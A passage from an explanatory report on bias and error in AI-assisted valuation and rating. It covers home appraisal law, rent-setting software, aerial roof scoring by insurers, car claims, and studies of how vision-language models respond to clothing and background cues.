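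Congress took up two of the task force's concerns in the ROAD Act, a housing law of 11 July 2026 that includes provisions on challenging a valuation. In such a challenge, usually called a reconsideration of value, the borrower asks the lender to review the figure and points out factual errors or better comparable sales. This process suits mistakes such as a missing bedroom, or a similar house across the street that the appraiser left out.

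Challenging a model's estimate is harder because the borrower may not know what data it used. Regulation B generally requires lenders to give applicants a copy of any written valuation for a first mortgage, including one from a model, but not to disclose the method behind it. It covers only valuations the lender receives. If Fannie Mae's model undervalues a home and the company does not offer to waive the appraisal, the borrower may have to pay for one without seeing the model's figure. One commenter on the 2025 rule asked that borrowers receive these estimates when a waiver relies on them, but the agencies said the request was outside the rule's scope.

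The ROAD Act also requires a study of a public appraisal database, due within 240 days, or by early March 2027. FHFA's existing public data are averages for neighbourhoods and larger areas. With a database of individual appraisals, researchers could examine which comparable sales and adjustments appraisers chose for similar homes, and developers could check the data their models had learned from. The database would also make details about people's homes public, so its designers would have to decide how much to leave out. The National Fair Housing Alliance has recommended robust implementation of the Act.

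### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest requirements on a list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not valuing a home. A lender's system that combined the two would probably count as high-risk, while a separate valuation model might not. Developers of high-risk systems have to examine their training data for possible bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest.

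Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 lending guidelines, an independent valuer should value the home before a bank makes a new loan. The valuer may use a statistical model for support but remains responsible for the figure. Banks can rely more on models when they monitor or update the values of homes that secure existing loans, a use the US rule does not cover. The guidelines call for models specific to the property and its location, and for regular tests against sale prices. Such tests would still miss any discount for race or class already in those prices.

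In the United Kingdom, a binding standard on AI from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, the professional body for valuers, has applied since March 2026. When AI has a material effect on their work, surveyors must tell clients in writing beforehand and record their own judgement of whether the output is reliable. Firms must also keep a register of risks, including bias. Like the US rule, the standard sets no limit on how far estimates may differ between groups. It binds only the institution's members and the firms it regulates, so it would not apply to a bank that valued a home with its own software and no surveyor.

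The EU and the UK prohibit indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact, in services such as lending. A borrower there could challenge an unjustified racial gap in valuations without having to show that the lender intended it.

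## AI that appraises or rates other things

Most homes eventually sell, and the sale price gives some check on earlier estimates. AI also helps set rents, underwrite insurance (decide whom to cover and at what premium), handle claims, price second-hand goods and rate people from photographs. In several of these uses, people may never learn the right answer.

| Use | What the model typically receives | Who bears an error | What may reveal it |
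|---|---|---|---|
| Home valuation | Records, past sales, sometimes photographs | Owner, buyer or taxpayer | The sale price, if the home sells |
| Rent setting | Occupancy and market data | Tenant, or the landlord of an empty apartment | Comparison with buildings priced another way |
| Insurance underwriting | Aerial images, location, credit history | Owner | An inspection, or claims from homes the insurer still covers |
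| Insurance claims | Claim details, images of damage | Claimant | An independent inspection or a lawsuit |
| Second-hand goods | A photograph and a description | Seller or buyer | The sale price, which the estimate may have set |
| Rating people | A photograph | The person in it | Often nothing |

Missing data is probably a problem in most of these uses too. A model that lacks facts about a roof may judge it by the street instead, which disadvantages people with good roofs on poor streets. Findings about furniture and clothes matter only where the model receives pictures or descriptions of them.

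### Rents

In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that it helped competing landlords coordinate their prices. The software uses occupancy and market data, so a tenant's belongings have no obvious way to affect the result. The bigger difference from home valuation is that the recommendation can become the price. If the software suggests $2,080 for an apartment that would otherwise rent for $2,000, and a tenant signs the lease, the recommendation appears accurate even though it raised the rent.

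Researchers therefore have to compare places that use the rent-pricing software with places that don't. According to Ranade's summary, Calder-Wang and Kim tracked landlords' adoption of it across 50 metropolitan areas and estimated that rents average about 4% higher in a market where all landlords use it. White House economists put the cost to renters at $3.8 billion in 2023. But studies of RealPage's 2017 purchase of Lease Rent Options, another pricing product, found no market-wide rise in rents from the merger.

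None of that work tested whether the cost falls more heavily on Black and Hispanic renters. Ranade tried to test this in a June 2026 study of 583 census tracts in ten metropolitan areas. The study compared each tract's rent growth from 2019 to 2023 with the share of its rental homes that belonged to five large landlords named in the Justice Department's complaint. Ranade reports that a doubling of the landlords' share was associated with 2.8 percentage points more rent growth. The more conservative of two significance tests gave a p-value of 0.086, so chance alone would produce a result this large about 9% of the time.

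The 2.8 points also overstate the effect of a doubling. The regression uses the natural logarithm of one plus the share, and the median share was about 22%. Doubling it to about 45% gives:

2.8 × (log 1.446 − log 1.223) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

It is uncertain even whether these landlords speed up or slow rent growth. When Ranade compared tracts within the same metropolitan area, those with more of these landlords had slower rent growth. The positive association came from differences between cities, since Dallas and Charlotte had many of these landlords and fast-rising rents, while San Francisco and San Jose had few of them and slow-rising rents.

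The racial comparison gave a clearer result. Within a metropolitan area, a larger share was associated with faster rent growth in mostly Black and Hispanic tracts and slower growth in mostly white ones. Ranade puts the difference at 5.9 points, or about one point when the share doubles from the median. The difference was statistically significant, but only 44 tracts were mostly Black and Hispanic, and it was no longer significant when Ranade raised the cutoff from 50% to 60% of residents. The study also measures who owned the buildings, not which rents were set by software, so it can't separate the effect of an algorithm from the effect of a large landlord.

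### Property insurance

The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Understanding How Insurance Companies Evaluate Roof Risk* (2026) tells homeowners that insurers may inspect a property in person or from the air. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes software that turns aerial images into roof condition scores and hazard indicators. Those scores may affect the terms of a policy, whether the insurer sends an inspector, and how it handles a claim.

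Some of these errors stay hidden from the insurer. Suppose a model flags 100 roofs as worn out, but 40 are sound. If the insurer renews none of the 100 policies, it receives no later claims from those homes, so its records never show the 40 mistakes. A bad roof that the model passed as sound may well lead to a claim. The insurer therefore learns more from errors that cost it money than from those that make owners lose their cover.

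An inspector can check whether a roof is sound, and some owners in disputes say their insurer was wrong. The San Francisco Standard's *Roof Wars*, which draws on interviews with more than 25 homeowners whose insurers had declined to renew their policies, reports that insurers cited roof damage that did not exist, often based on discoloured pixels in low-resolution images. S&P Global (2025) describes wider concern among regulators about bias and data quality. These individual cases and warnings don't establish how often roof scores are wrong, or whether they are wrong more often in poor or Black areas. Measuring that would require inspecting a random sample of homes.

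The Consumer Federation of America (2025), a campaign group, calculated that the typical homeowner with a lower credit score pays almost double what an otherwise identical neighbour pays for home insurance, a difference of $1,996 a year. It points out that insurers don't lend money, and that Black and Hispanic owners tend to have weaker credit histories. An insurer could answer that owners with low scores make more claims, which a comparison of premiums does not test.

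In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) also reported a stark racial gap in premiums between ZIP codes. It used regressions to adjust for differences such as housing density, but says in its appendices that this method does not prove a causal link between a neighbourhood's racial makeup and its premiums.

Claims data would be a better test of whether the premiums are fair. If 10,000 homes each have a 5% chance of a claim in a year, about 500 will claim, and the number will usually fall between 457 and 543. A model that predicted 600 claims would clearly be overestimating the risk. A hailstorm can hit thousands of homes at once, so the comparison would need several years of data. It would also work only for groups, because an owner who makes no claim this year can't tell from that whether the premium was too high.

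The federation wants states to stop insurers from setting premiums by ZIP code or smaller areas. Using larger areas would narrow the gap, but owners on low-risk streets would pay for risks elsewhere. Similarly, removing the neighbourhood from a valuation model shifts errors from some owners to others. The federation also proposes that insurers test their models for disparate impact and publish the results, which would help show how much of the gap reflects risk.

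In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners, allege that the way State Farm processes insurance claims has discriminatory effects. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2023, finding that they had plausibly alleged a connection between the company's policy and racial disparities, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). She ruled only on whether the allegations were strong enough for the case to continue, and she dismissed some of the other legal claims.

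A bill before the Hawaii State Legislature (2026) would bar insurers from making certain adverse decisions based only on aerial images and AI. It would also give owners access to the image and a chance to rebut it or repair the fault. This would make errors easier to find, because an owner may notice that the supposed damage is a shadow or that the roof belongs to the house next door.

### Second-hand goods and written-off cars

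People who ask a chatbot to price a necklace usually supply little more than a photograph, and Lee found that the setting of the photograph could triple the estimate. Sellers are less likely to notice when an estimate is too low than when it is too high. If a seller lists a $200 chain for $600 on a chatbot's advice, it will probably stay unsold, and the seller will learn that the estimate was too high. At $60 it may sell within the hour, which will seem to confirm the price, so people affected by undervaluation may never complain.

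When a crash destroys a car, no sale can reveal what it was worth beforehand, so the insurer pays an estimate called its "actual cash value". Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026) reports that in April a federal appeals court broke up a class action covering 90,000 vehicles. The court held, 10 to 7, that State Farm had a right to show it had paid individual owners a fair market value.

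If an insurer underpaid each of 90,000 car owners by $300, it would keep $27 million, but hardly anyone would sue alone over $300. This problem would arise whether people or software valued the cars. Car valuations are easier to check than most of the others in this section because plenty of similar cars sell every week. A regulator could compare a sample of payments with those sales.

### Backgrounds in a test with right answers

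Counting questions have definite answers, so researchers can tell when a background is causing mistakes. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas-style logo or a third leg to a bird. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, which covered seven subjects, they averaged 17% accuracy, and about three quarters of their answers matched the familiar version.

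Removing the backgrounds raised average accuracy by 21 points, to 38%. Asking the models to double-check, or to rely only on details in the image, made little difference. These models are old, and newer ones may count much better.

For flags and game boards, removing the background meant redrawing the picture until it no longer resembled the original. The 21 points therefore measure the effect of any recognisable context, not just scenery. Scenery also doesn't affect how many legs a bird has, but a park behind a house does affect the house's price. The experiment did not involve wealth, race or prices.

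### Ratings of people

Most research on status cues in pictures of people relies on judgements that nobody can check. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) generated 500 faces and made about 50 versions of each, changing one feature at a time. Six openly available models then made about 28 million judgements, choosing between paired descriptions such as wealthy or poor, home owner or renter, and honest or fraudulent.

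Clothing had the largest effect. For thin people, business dress raised the share of favourable answers by 9 percentage points, averaged over all 25 pairs, while worn or distressed clothes lowered it by 18. The clothing pictures show the whole body and the originals only the head and shoulders, so the framing may explain some of each change. It doesn't explain the 28-point gap between the two outfits, since both are shown full-length. Changes in appearance strongly affected whether models chose "wealthy" but had almost no effect on whether they chose "honest".

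Cherep and colleagues reached a similar result using a different method. They had software search for edits that made models more likely to pick a job candidate, and the edits it found repeatedly put the candidate in formal business clothes and a professional setting.

Surroundings can change a rating even when the person and their clothes stay the same. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, used pictures that show the same person in low-, middle- and high-income settings, in different countries and in different places of worship. They asked six open models to list the person's moral, ethical and political values, and collected 4.8 million responses.

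In most cases, the setting hardly changed how warm or competent the listed values sounded. But for Qwen3.6-27B, the share of ethical values conveying warmth fell from 71% in low-income settings to 43% in high-income ones, while the share conveying competence rose from 24% to 31%. Two other models showed the same pattern.

Howard and colleagues also compared the answers with the World Values Survey, in which people on lower incomes express more support for authority, such as confidence in the police. All six models instead attributed more of these values to people in richer settings. With only three income levels, one model could easily produce this order by chance. Agreement among six is better evidence, although they all received the same pictures. The pattern was weaker but still present when a written description replaced the image, so some of the association comes from language, as it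 did with the necklace.

The survey is an imperfect benchmark because it records what people say about themselves, while the models were describing strangers. Even a model that matched the survey perfectly would be wrong about many individuals.

For *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a much larger set of more than 30 million synthetic images, most of them showing two people side by side doing everyday activities. They asked three small open models what each person was doing, who was struggling, who had traits such as honesty, and whom to choose for a role. The answers often conflicted. For example, the models tended to describe Asian people as struggling with tasks but still selected them for roles more often than people from many other groups. They also tended to select urban people and pass over plumbers.

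With so many images, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, and some of the results look like noise, such as the mafia scoring well on morality. Still, the conflicts suggest that a developer can't predict a model's decisions from its answers about stereotypes.

The wording of a test also affects what it measures. In one test, Chen and colleagues told models to approximate how people in society might judge others, then asked which of two people looked likely to have the higher income. A model could answer by describing a stereotype it would not apply in practice.

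None of these experiments asked a model to estimate a rent, a premium or a home price, and none followed real people affected by a rating. They show which cues a model responds to, which helps an auditor decide what to test, but they don't measure how much money is at stake.

### When software is easier to audit than people

One argument for software is that it can be tested on a much larger scale than human appraisers. Cherep and colleagues sent more than 1.8 million requests to models, whereas the paired test of appraisers in Baltimore produced six pairs of valuations. An appraiser may also behave differently when a tester is watching. A developer who finds a fault in a model can correct it for every customer at once, while retraining an appraiser changes only that appraiser's work.

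This is a strong argument for the models that researchers can reach, which are mostly open models and commercial chatbots. Insurers' own systems are harder to reach, since companies generally do not disclose their algorithms, according to the Consumer Federation of America. Even a lawsuit may not reveal them quickly. *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (Haska and Younas, 2023, since updated), a case summary, records that a court refused in January 2025 to order State Farm to hand over evidence the plaintiffs had requested. The two sides were still gathering evidence in February 2026, more than three years after the case began.

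Outside testers need to submit altered cases in the format the company uses and receive the same scores its staff would, but they don't need the source code. According to Insurify's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*, the insurance industry's standard-setting organisation is piloting a tool for auditing AI discrimination. The tool's value will depend on whether it tests the models' outputs or only collects companies' descriptions of their procedures.

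A test result also applies only to the version tested. In the experiment by Kolli and colleagues, clothing and other cues shifted Gemma-4's socioeconomic and appearance judgements 42% less than Gemma-3's, though the two models differed in size as well as age. Newer versions can also do worse. Howard and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 reversed the survey's pattern on authority more strongly than the older Qwen2.5 did. A company would have to record which version produced each decision, keep that version available, and repeat the tests after every update. Otherwise, when an owner challenges an old roof score, the company may test a different model from the one that produced it.

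Repeated queries are a good way to expose inconsistency. If a roof's score falls when the only change is a tarpaulin on the neighbour's house, the model has made an error, whichever score is closer to the truth. An inspector is still needed to find the correct score. Nobody can correctly rate a stranger's honesty or moral values from a photograph, so the best correction may be to give no rating. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of the prompts about people's values, and Howard and colleagues suggest that refusal could be the preferable response.

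Easy access is also risky, because sellers can use it to find out what raises a price. In the experiments by Cherep and colleagues, the more effective automated searches often raised the probability that a model chose a picture by 0.1 to 0.3 more than a single round of editing did. A company could reduce that risk by giving unlimited queries only to registered testers, provided that it does not also choose the testers.
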